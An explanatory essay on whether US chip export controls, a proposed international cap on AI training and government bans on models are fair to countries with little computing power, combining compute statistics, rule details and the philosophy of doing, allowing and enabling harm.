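# Fairness of limits on computing power for frontier AI towards countries that lack it

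## Computing power and the countries that have little of it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build these models, and run them for users, on very large numbers of specialised chips, whose computing power is called compute for short. Most of the world's compute is in the United States, with a smaller part in China and almost none in poor countries. The United States government restricts which foreigners may buy the chips, and some proposals for making AI safer would cap training everywhere. Such limits also fall on countries that already have little compute and did little to create the danger. Whether the limits are fair to those countries, and what the countries can claim in return, depends partly on moral argument, but first on facts about what compute does, who has it, and why so many countries lack it.

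### Training, inference and the units of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI, which skilled people combine. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, so they are hard to withhold. But chips are physical goods made by a handful of firms, and a seller or a government can refuse to supply them.

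Training a model means using chips to process a huge amount of text, images or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output is good enough. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for a training run once, whereas every request adds a small inference cost. In *Compute* (2025), the World Bank expects that inference could eventually use more compute than training.

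The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of a 10²³ FLOP training run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. An H100, a chip the American company Nvidia launched in 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At full speed, one H100 would need a little over three years to reach 10²³ FLOP, and a thousand would need a little over a day. Real runs take longer because no operator keeps every chip fully busy.

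Analysts measure stocks of chips in H100-equivalents. In its database *AI Chip Owners*, the research group Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that it leaves out memory and software, so two countries with the same total may get quite different amounts of useful work from their chips.

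### Using, running and training models

A country can lack the ability to use strong models, to adapt and run models on hardware it governs, or to train frontier models. These abilities differ so much in cost that saying a country "lacks AI" means little without specifying which one it lacks.

People can use a strong AI model even if their country has no AI chips. They need a phone or computer, electricity, an internet connection, perhaps a subscription, and a foreign company willing to serve their country. Most people in the poorest countries lack at least one of these. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 27% in low-income countries. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) reports that only 9% of 15- to 24-year-olds across 15 African countries have basic computer skills.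 The company or its government can also cut off access, and according to *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information and its Impact* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026), users can neither audit the systems nor adapt them to local conditions.

To adapt and run a model itself, a country needs chips subject to its own law, a building that can power and cool them, and engineers to maintain them. The number of chips depends first on the size of the model, because its parameters must fit in the chips' memory. A model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits in the 80 gigabytes of a single H100. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which in practice requires sixteen H100s, or two ordinary AI servers. Those sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts at full load. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly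 twice as much power as its chips, so the total is about 22 kilowatts, or as much as some eighteen American homes use. The World Bank puts the price of a cutting-edge chip at $30,000 to $40,000, so sixteen cost around half a million dollars.

That buys one copy of a large model, which can serve only a limited number of people at once. A national service needs many copies. India's government funds a public pool of about 18,000 AI chips for start-ups and researchers, according to Brookings. A poor state could still afford a few servers, but steady electricity and trained staff may be harder to get. Renting chips from a foreign cloud company avoids both problems but leaves the hardware under another country's law.

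Training frontier models requires computing power on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had also committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers in that comparison, had about 615,000 H100-equivalents. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a country that bought just enough chips for one large run would still lack the compute for the experiments needed to learn how to do it well. Okonji (2026), in *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute*, reports an analyst's estimate that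 all of Africa has 500 to 600 megawatts of live data-centre capacity for all purposes, which is less than a third of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts.

By this standard, nearly every country falls short of the frontier, including Germany and Japan. The low-capability countries, a smaller group, cannot train frontier models and also have little compute of their own for running models trained by others.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

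Companies treat the size of their chip stocks as a trade secret, so every figure here is an estimate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a total Epoch AI worked out from chip sales. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the total at 17.1 million, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a two-year-old count would be less than a tenth of today's total.

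Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026, is the newest count of AI compute by location. It uses customs records and data on domestic production to work out where chips ended up. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for Europe, Japan, the Gulf states, India and everyone else. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, breaks the same count down by year and gives the American share as 60% to 63% in 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The Chinese share is the least certain figure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total.

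*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had used a different method, a list of 500 large computing clusters, and put the American share at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Epoch AI, which has since retired the list, estimated that it covered only 10% to 20% of world capacity. The agreement between the two methods is some reassurance that the American share is around three quarters.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, which infers ownership from chip makers' revenues, company disclosures and analysts' reports. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. A government can therefore have a large data centre on its territory and still depend on a foreign firm,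 and on that firm's government, for how it is run. Most of the five companies' compute probably goes to uses other than frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI lists advertising and content recommendation among the large uses at Google and Meta.

None of these counts groups countries by income. The World Bank does so in broader data on co-location centres, which rent space to many customers and house all sorts of computers. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of these centres' capacity, upper-middle-income countries 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5%, and low-income countries, with 9% of the world's people, less than 0.1%.

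### Two figures that circulate without their origins

Articles on this subject often state that only 32 countries host AI data centres and that Africa and Latin America together have 3% of AI compute. Brookings gives both figures.

The figure of 32 comes from researchers at Oxford. For their first census, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) used the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies, as they stood in October 2023, to list every "cloud region" (a cluster of data centres around a city) and the types of Nvidia chip offered there. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries had AI chips, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. The researchers called countries with chips good enough for training the "Compute North", those with chips suited to inference the "Compute South", and the rest, by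 far the largest group, "Compute Deserts".

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) repeated the exercise with nine companies that together have about 70% of the market. It is the source of the widely cited number of countries with AI chips, but reports of that number differ. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives 32, ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives 33, and Deloitte quotes the Oxford researchers as saying 34, of which 24 have chips fit for training. The underlying data appear to be the same, since The Decoder's count of 87 American, 39 Chinese and 6 European sites adds up to the 132 regions with AI chips that ITPro reports.

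The claim that "32 countries host AI data centres" loosely paraphrases a count of the countries where a few big companies rent out AI chips. The count leaves out government supercomputers and local firms' clusters, and it treats a country with a handful of old chips the same as one with many new ones. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which adopts the method, gives as the method's main limitation that it shows which types of chip are available in a place but not how many.

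The 3% cannot have come from the Oxford census either, because the census does not record amounts of computing power. Brookings gives no visible source for the figure, and neither does a Mail & Guardian opinion piece that puts it at "less than 3%". The figure may well be about right. In the 2023 census, Africa and Latin America had 7 of the 101 regions with AI chips, and all seven offered only the V100, a chip from 2017. The analyst whom Okonji quotes puts Africa's share of global compute below 1%, and the World Bank puts sub-Saharan Africa's share of co-location capacity at 1%. These figures are safer to rely on than the undocumented 3%.

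### What a country can run without frontier compute

A country with a few servers can have a good model without training one. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the models, run them and train them further on local languages or records. Closed models stay on their owners' machines, and users reach them over the internet.

Open models can perform well. The World Bank cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that high performance is possible with less compute, and expects that its open releases could make AI development more feasible for countries with few resources. Small models have also improved. Stanford HAI reports that on several benchmarks OLMo 3.1 Think 32B comes close to Grok 4, a frontier model from mid-2025 with nearly 90 times as many parameters. A model of OLMo's size fits on one H100.

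Downloadable models matter a great deal for any claim that limits on compute shut poor countries out of AI, because a ministry that has downloaded a model keeps it, whatever a foreign government later decides. It is harder to establish how far such a model falls short of the best closed ones, since benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

It is also uncertain where the next open model will come from. Developing one takes a great deal of compute, and the leading developers of open models are Chinese. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese companies show signs of having been developed with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the companies could only have rented abroad or smuggled. American rules of November 2026 aim to stop the rentals. If they succeed, open models may improve more slowly for everyone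 who relies on them, including countries not named in any rule.

### Why so many countries lack compute

Income explains much of the gap in computing power. According to the World Bank, low- and middle-income countries other than China produce 19% of world output and have 16% of co-location capacity, so their share of ordinary data centres is roughly what their income would predict. But they have only 1% of the capacity of the world's 500 leading supercomputers, so something besides average income must explain why they have so few of the most powerful machines. One reason is scale, since a large AI data centre costs billions of dollars and investors charge more, or stay away, where they see political and economic risk. Another is weak demand, which makes a data centre a poor investment. Low-income countries bought practically none of the cloud services that the United States exported in 2023.

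Unreliable electricity is a separate obstacle that money alone does not remove quickly. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) reports an average of 87 blackouts a year for countries in sub-Saharan Africa, against one for North America. An operator there has to pay for backup power as well as expensive chips. Skilled people are also scarce, and many people trained in poor countries leave for better-paid work abroad. Those who stay often lack computing power, as Tsado and Lee (2024) report in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs*. Both run organisations that promote African AI, so their figure is best treated as a rough indication.

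The market for AI chips is also concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. The World Bank argues that this concentration limits supply and keeps prices high, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on whether it is excessive. Nobody set out to exclude countries such as Malawi or Nepal, but a few identifiable firms gain from the high prices.

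Until recently, foreign restrictions explained little of the shortage of computing power outside China. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found old chips across most of the world in 2023. They concluded that export controls could not explain this, since the controls did not apply to most of those countries. They thought it more likely that new chips reached American data centres first, close to Nvidia and to the largest customers. According to ChinaTalk, the American rule of November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts buyers whose headquarters are in the United States. The rule is meant to stop chips from being diverted to China.

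Brazil has nine of the world's 500 leading supercomputers. It can pay for chips and power them, so if the United States refuses an export licence, that refusal is why Brazil goes without. In a low-income country with a blackout every few days, lifting every restriction would change very little. A lasting worldwide limit would affect that country only later, once it had the money to buy the chips and the grid to power them.

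## Three ways of limiting access: chip export controls, training caps and model bans

A government can limit access to frontier AI by keeping chips from reaching a buyer, forbidding training runs above a certain size, or ordering a company to withhold a finished model. The United States has restricted chip exports since 2022, and in June 2026 it made a company withdraw two models. A worldwide cap on training has only been proposed. These measures are mostly aimed at China or a few large AI companies, but they also affect other countries, and the details of each rule determine which ones.

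### American authority over chips made abroad

The US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes American export rules, placed controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A company must apply for a licence to send a controlled chip to a listed country, and BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. It may presume approval and refuse only for a particular reason, presume denial unless the applicant shows why it should make an exception, or review each case with neither presumption.

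TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, and they may never enter the United States. BIS controls them through foreign direct product rules, which apply American export law to goods made abroad if their maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. A chip covered by such a rule remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a foreign-made server, according to the National Law Review (2026). A Malaysian company that sells a Thai company a server with Taiwanese-made chips inside may therefore need permission from the US government, even though no American took part in the sale.

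The rules measure chips by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that pack enough performance into a small area, according to the National Law Review. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, did not count towards the quotas that BIS announced in 2025, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025).

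### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed AI chips for most of the world. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country, and it sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in a group of close allies were exempt. For countries under an American arms embargo, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed denial whatever the quantity. Every other country received a quota (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025).

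The quota was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval of applications until a country reached that total and refuse them afterwards. A government could double its country's quota through an agreement with the United States, according to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025).

Every country in the middle tier had the same quota, whatever its size or wealth. Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and Malawi were all in this tier. At the World Bank's price of $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, filling the quota would have cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion, not counting buildings and electricity. Malawi would not have come close to filling it. A richer country with ambitions in AI could have, but it would then have had about 3% of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. This gap was deliberate. Jake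 Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries.

Small orders were exempt and did not count against a country's quota. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) gives the limit for these orders as 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s. That is enough to run about a hundred copies of a trillion-parameter model, at sixteen chips per copy. The exemption mattered more to poor countries than the quota did, since it covered any purchase they were likely to make, but arms-embargoed countries could not use it.

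The rule also let large companies apply for a standing permission to build data centres abroad. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could put up to 7% of its controlled chips in any one country outside that group, provided it kept at least 75% within the group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. These chips did not count against the host country's quota, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore have installed 70,000 of them in Kenya, more than Kenya's own buyers could have imported under the quota in three years. So the rule limited the chips a middle-tier country could own much more tightly than the foreign-owned chips it could host.

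The rule also covered finished models. Companies would have needed permission to send the parameters of a closed model to most countries if training had taken 10²⁶ FLOP or more. BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. The control applied to the model's files, so it did not cover customers who only sent requests to the model over the internet.

The quotas never took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026, describing it as one that "has never been enforced" (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The quotas are therefore evidence of what one government was prepared to do, but they cannot explain why any country lacks chips today.

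### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

The replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is mainly meant to close a gap in the controls on China. Chinese companies could not freely buy the best chips, but they could rent them in other countries, including some in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and adds that BIS had lobbied for a new law to give it authority over rentals. The law firm infers that BIS thought it needed such a law, so the legal basis of the new rule is open to dispute.

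Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from listed countries. That is the computing power of about 758 H100s. BIS adds up capacity across linked sites, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing power between several buildings. A company counts as coming from a listed country if its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

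The condition still applies after the chips are delivered, so a data centre that later starts renting above the threshold to such a company needs permission from BIS. Suppliers must also find out how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the operator will not provide that information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

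Katten describes only one exclusion from this data-centre rule, for computing power used solely to recommend products or content, as shops and social media platforms do. The exclusion does not cover any system that generates text or images, so a medical chatbot would not qualify.

#### The countries on the list

The law firm Katten names 24 restricted countries plus Macau. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also some of the world's poorest countries: Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, counts 22 and does not name them all, so one of the two counts is probably out of date.

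This list consists of countries under an American arms embargo, and BIS did not draw it up with AI in mind. Most of the poor countries on it are there because of civil war or violent repression. No one has suggested, for example, that the Central African Republic is close to training a dangerous model. A government could still have a reason to keep powerful chips out of a war zone, or to fear that someone there would resell them to China, but the list does not distinguish countries that raise these concerns from those that don't.

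For a Congolese company, the effect depends on whether it wants to rent chips or own them. A data centre in Europe could rent it sixteen H100s and remain far below the threshold. The operator might still turn the company away, because checking a small customer from a listed country takes time and the operator could lose its supply of chips if it made a mistake. If the company wanted to import the same sixteen chips, its supplier would need a licence, which BIS refuses by default.

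China has a somewhat easier route. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing case by case applications to send China and Macau H200-class chips, which are slightly older than the best (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Katten reports that direct sales to the other listed countries still face a presumption of denial. A university in Haiti that wanted sixteen H200s would thus start from a worse position than a buyer in China, the controls' main target.

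#### Five countries that need licences because of smuggling

The rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but does not place them under an embargo. BIS will judge applications case by case, considering how well each country polices its own exports and how far it cooperates with BIS. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in deals among companies that the United States has already approved.

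Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence in the five countries, though their suppliers must file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian company that wants to build one next door has to apply. Brazilians can still rent computing power from the American company, but they lose some of their ability to own it.

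The rule also applies if a country tries to avoid the controls by designing its own chips and paying a foreign factory to make them. Factories need a licence to ship certain advanced chips, whatever the destination, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. According to Holland & Knight, only designers based in Taiwan or certain groups of friendly countries can become "authorised". Designers elsewhere, such as in Israel, can only apply for approval.

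BIS still applies licence requirements from before 2025 to two further groups of countries that it lists on security grounds. Most poor countries are on none of these lists, so a buyer in Malawi or Kenya can import AI chips without a licence or a quota.

### China's draft controls

China has begun to build a similar system. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

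China's treatment of open-weight models matters especially to poor countries because Chinese companies make the best ones. China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public and promise simpler licensing for open-source exports. Future open-weight models may still need a licence from Beijing, even if it is easy to get. ChinaTalk reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

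### A worldwide cap on training

Export controls let the state that imposes them carry on as before, whereas a training cap would apply to everyone. The most detailed proposal for a cap, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), includes the full text of a draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group which believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods. The treaty would halt progress towards such systems until researchers know how to build them safely, which could take decades.

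The draft sets its limits by the size of a training run. Anyone may carry out a run below 10²² FLOP without permission. For a larger run, the developer must report it in advance, hand over the code and data for review, and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run. The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. The technical body that runs the agreement may make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

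To enforce these limits, the draft restricts where chips can be. Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s must be at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Owners may keep their chips and use them remotely. A smaller group can stay anywhere, as long as nobody networks it with others to get around the limit.

The chip limit and the training limits complement each other, because sixteen H100s are too slow to reach the ceiling in a useful time. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 16-bit numbers (16 × 989 trillion). Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, or 6.3 × 10¹⁵. Dividing each threshold by this rate gives the following times.

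| Size of run | What the draft agreement does at this size | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Requires a report and approval | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Bans further training of existing models | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans all training | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate shorter training times, about a week for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. They assume that training uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and that the chips run at 50% of full speed. Under either set of assumptions, a small laboratory could do modest work without inspectors but could not secretly train a large model.

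The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, an open model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the cap. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could together have passed the cap in about 25 minutes at 40% of full speed. India's public pool of 18,000 chips could pass it in less than two days if every chip were as fast as an H100. The cap would therefore bind India and other middle-income countries as well as the companies at the frontier.

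Adapting a model to a local language would usually remain possible. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A run of 10²² FLOP, which a government could do on sixteen chips without telling anyone, is therefore enough to train a model with 32 billion parameters on about 52 billion tokens. That is almost certainly more text than exists in digital form in Chichewa, the most widely spoken language of Malawi.

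#### What the agreement offers countries without an AI industry

The preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, but none of the fifteen articles requires anyone to give chips, models, money or training to countries that lack them. Countries that join mostly get permissions. They can buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, keep running existing models, and do research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling. Membership would be cheap because the regular budget comes from the members of the executive council, initially the United States and China, which would also control the rules.

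Scher and colleagues suggest in their commentary that security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure could encourage countries to join. They also outline an early stage in which countries pool resources so that each does not have to run its own programme. Neither idea appears in the articles, though permission to buy chips would do little for a country that cannot afford them.

Two provisions could leave such a country worse off. One allows the executive council to limit the world's annual production of AI chips to what is needed to replace old ones and allow modest growth. Countries that already have chips could then maintain their stock, while a country with none would have to compete for a small surplus, probably at high prices.

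The other restricts research, covering both work that would greatly reduce the computing power needed to train general-purpose AI and the design of more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues include this restriction because more efficient training would let people build dangerous models with few chips. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. But the same progress brings capable models within reach of countries with little computing power. Over five years at that rate, the number of operations needed would fall by a factor of about 240, and a successful ban would prevent most of that fall. Existing models would still be available, so these countries would lose only future improvements.

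Countries that stay out would do much worse. Members would by default refuse to sell them AI chips. They could buy other chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, including the processors in most phones and laptops, only if the agreement's technical body authorised and tracked the sale. They could still rent AI chips located in member countries, although the commentary mentions that members could ban this too. The draft permits sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes against any country that tries to build superintelligence. Before leaving the agreement, a member must give up its large groups of chips or make them unusable.

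For most countries without an AI industry, joining the agreement would be the only sensible choice, even if they disliked the terms. Scher and colleagues expect that nearly all states would join once the United States and China had.

### The calls of 2026 to pace AI development

Some employees of AI companies also want slower progress, but they ask for less than a treaty. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools could eventually make a cap enforceable, but they would not settle how large a training run anyone may carry out or what countries without an AI industry would receive.

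Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, went into more detail in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

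All of these measures apply to companies at the frontier. They would neither take chips or models away from Malawi or Brazil nor provide any. A delay of two or three months at the frontier would hardly matter to a country where most people do not use the strongest models. For a poor country, this is the mildest of the proposals, but it leaves the distribution of computing power unchanged.

### Bans on access to finished models

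Export controls and training caps act slowly, because existing chips last for years and trained models remain in use. A ban on a closed model works at once, because the company that runs it can block a group of users, or everyone, on the day the order arrives.

The United States did something similar in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework to let the government see the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly created no licence requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), describes the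 outcome as a licensing system in practice.

The episode lasted only nineteen days, and users could turn to other models, but it showed that the American government was willing to use export law in this way. In a country with no chips, hospitals, schools and companies can use frontier AI only through a foreign service. If they come to depend on one, an American order can interrupt their work without warning.

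### Whom the limits bind and what they take away

The three kinds of limit differ in what a country loses, and in whether the state behind the limit gives up anything itself.

| Limit | Whom it binds | What a low-capability country loses | Whether the limiting state binds itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | Anyone who sells or hosts chips under American law | Almost all chips of its own if it is under an arms embargo; otherwise little at present | No |
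| Training cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Developers everywhere, including in the United States and China | The option of training larger models later, and some cheaper models | Yes, though it keeps the models it already has |
| Model ban | The company that runs the model | Use of that model, immediately | Only if its own people lose the model too |

Whether a state accepts a limit itself is some evidence of why it wants the limit. If it forbids others to do what it continues to do, they have reason to suspect that it wants to protect its lead. US chip controls do not restrict training in the United States, and American companies are exempt from the new licence in the five smuggling-risk countries. Under the training cap, the United States would give up more than any other country, since it has most of the computing power and the strongest developers. But countries would still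 be unequal, because American and Chinese companies could keep running models they had already trained far above the ceiling, and nobody else could train models to match them.

A country can sometimes make up for one kind of limit with the access it still has. If it cannot import chips, its people can use models over the internet. If a foreign government cuts off those models, the country can run a downloaded model on its own chips. The Democratic Republic of the Congo would struggle to do either. Its companies face a presumption of denial when they try to buy chips, which makes them more dependent on services that another government can cut off.

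## Whether denying access wrongs a country or only fails to help it

When the United States refuses a licence for sixteen chips that a Congolese company wants to buy, it may be harming people in the Congo or merely declining to help them. The difference matters because most people accept a strict duty not to harm strangers (a negative duty) but only a weaker duty to help them (a positive duty). Patten, in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, describes a common view that combines this contrast with the factual claim that rich countries do not cause poverty abroad. On that view, whatever they give to relieve it is charity. A government that restricts chips could likewise argue that it has taken nothing from anyone.

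The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland discuss what makes a duty strict in their book *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016). Barry explains in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (2019) that the stricter a duty is, the harder it is to justify breaking it by pointing to the burden of keeping it or the good that breaking it would do. Anyone who breaks a strict duty must also take on considerable burdens to put things right. So if refusing the licence harms people, commercial advantage would hardly justify it, and the United States might owe compensation. If the refusal only fails to help, the United States may still owe something, but less. In his *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty*, Barry holds that the duty of affluent people to help others in severe need requires moderate sacrifices, not large ones.

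### Doing, allowing and enabling harm

Barry and Øverland distinguish between doing, allowing and enabling harm. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains the distinction with their example of a cart on a hill. If Sue pushes the cart and it injures Bill at the bottom, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she fails to put a rock in its way, she allows harm. If a rock in the cart's path would stop it and Sue takes the rock away, she enables harm. In this last case, Sue's action affected the outcome, but no complete causal process, such as a transfer of energy, runs from her to Bill's injury.

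Woollard cites surveys in which Barry, Lindauer and Øverland found that people disagree about whether Sue does harm when she removes the rock. People are more likely to think she does harm if she knew what would happen and could easily have left the rock alone.

Barry places enabling harm closer to doing harm than to allowing it, because a person who enables harm "gives rise to cost". The test is whether the harm would have happened without that person. If Sue removes a rock that was protecting Bill, he would have been safe without her, because the rock would have stayed in place. If she only fails to put a rock there, he would have been hurt without her too. A review of *Responding to Global Poverty* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether cost can explain the distinction, because working out the cost already depends on how each person was causally involved. If so, the test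 cannot show why enabling is worse than allowing, but it still helps to tell them apart.

### Refusing to give, forbidding a sale, and blocking a foreign seller

A state that doesn't give chips away allows other countries to go without them. Malawi would have no more H100s if the United States had never existed, so any American duty to supply them for free would be a positive duty, that is, a duty to help.

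A state's ban on sales by private firms based there is harder to classify. Suppose a Brazilian company can pay for 2,000 H100s and Nvidia wants to sell them, but the American government refuses a licence. The Brazilian company is no worse off than it would be if the United States, and therefore Nvidia, did not exist, but it is worse off than it would be if the government had not refused. The second comparison makes more sense, because Nvidia makes its own decisions and had decided to sell.

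Woollard thinks it also matters who owns whatever would have prevented the harm. In her example, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who cannot move, and a parked car would stop it. Bob does harm if he drives off in Victor's car, but only allows harm if the car is his own, although Woollard does not treat driving it away as equivalent to standing by. If Bob had a snake bite and needed a hospital, he would be permitted to take his own car but not Victor's.

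The chips belong to Nvidia, which has agreed to sell them, so the American government is unlike a man moving his own car. According to Barry, Woollard's theory implies that someone also does harm by taking away protection that a third party lets the victim use. A government that stops an agreed sale resembles someone who drives off in a car that a neighbour left there for Victor. The government can reply that it has authority over companies on its own territory, and that Americans may decide together what their industry supplies to foreigners.

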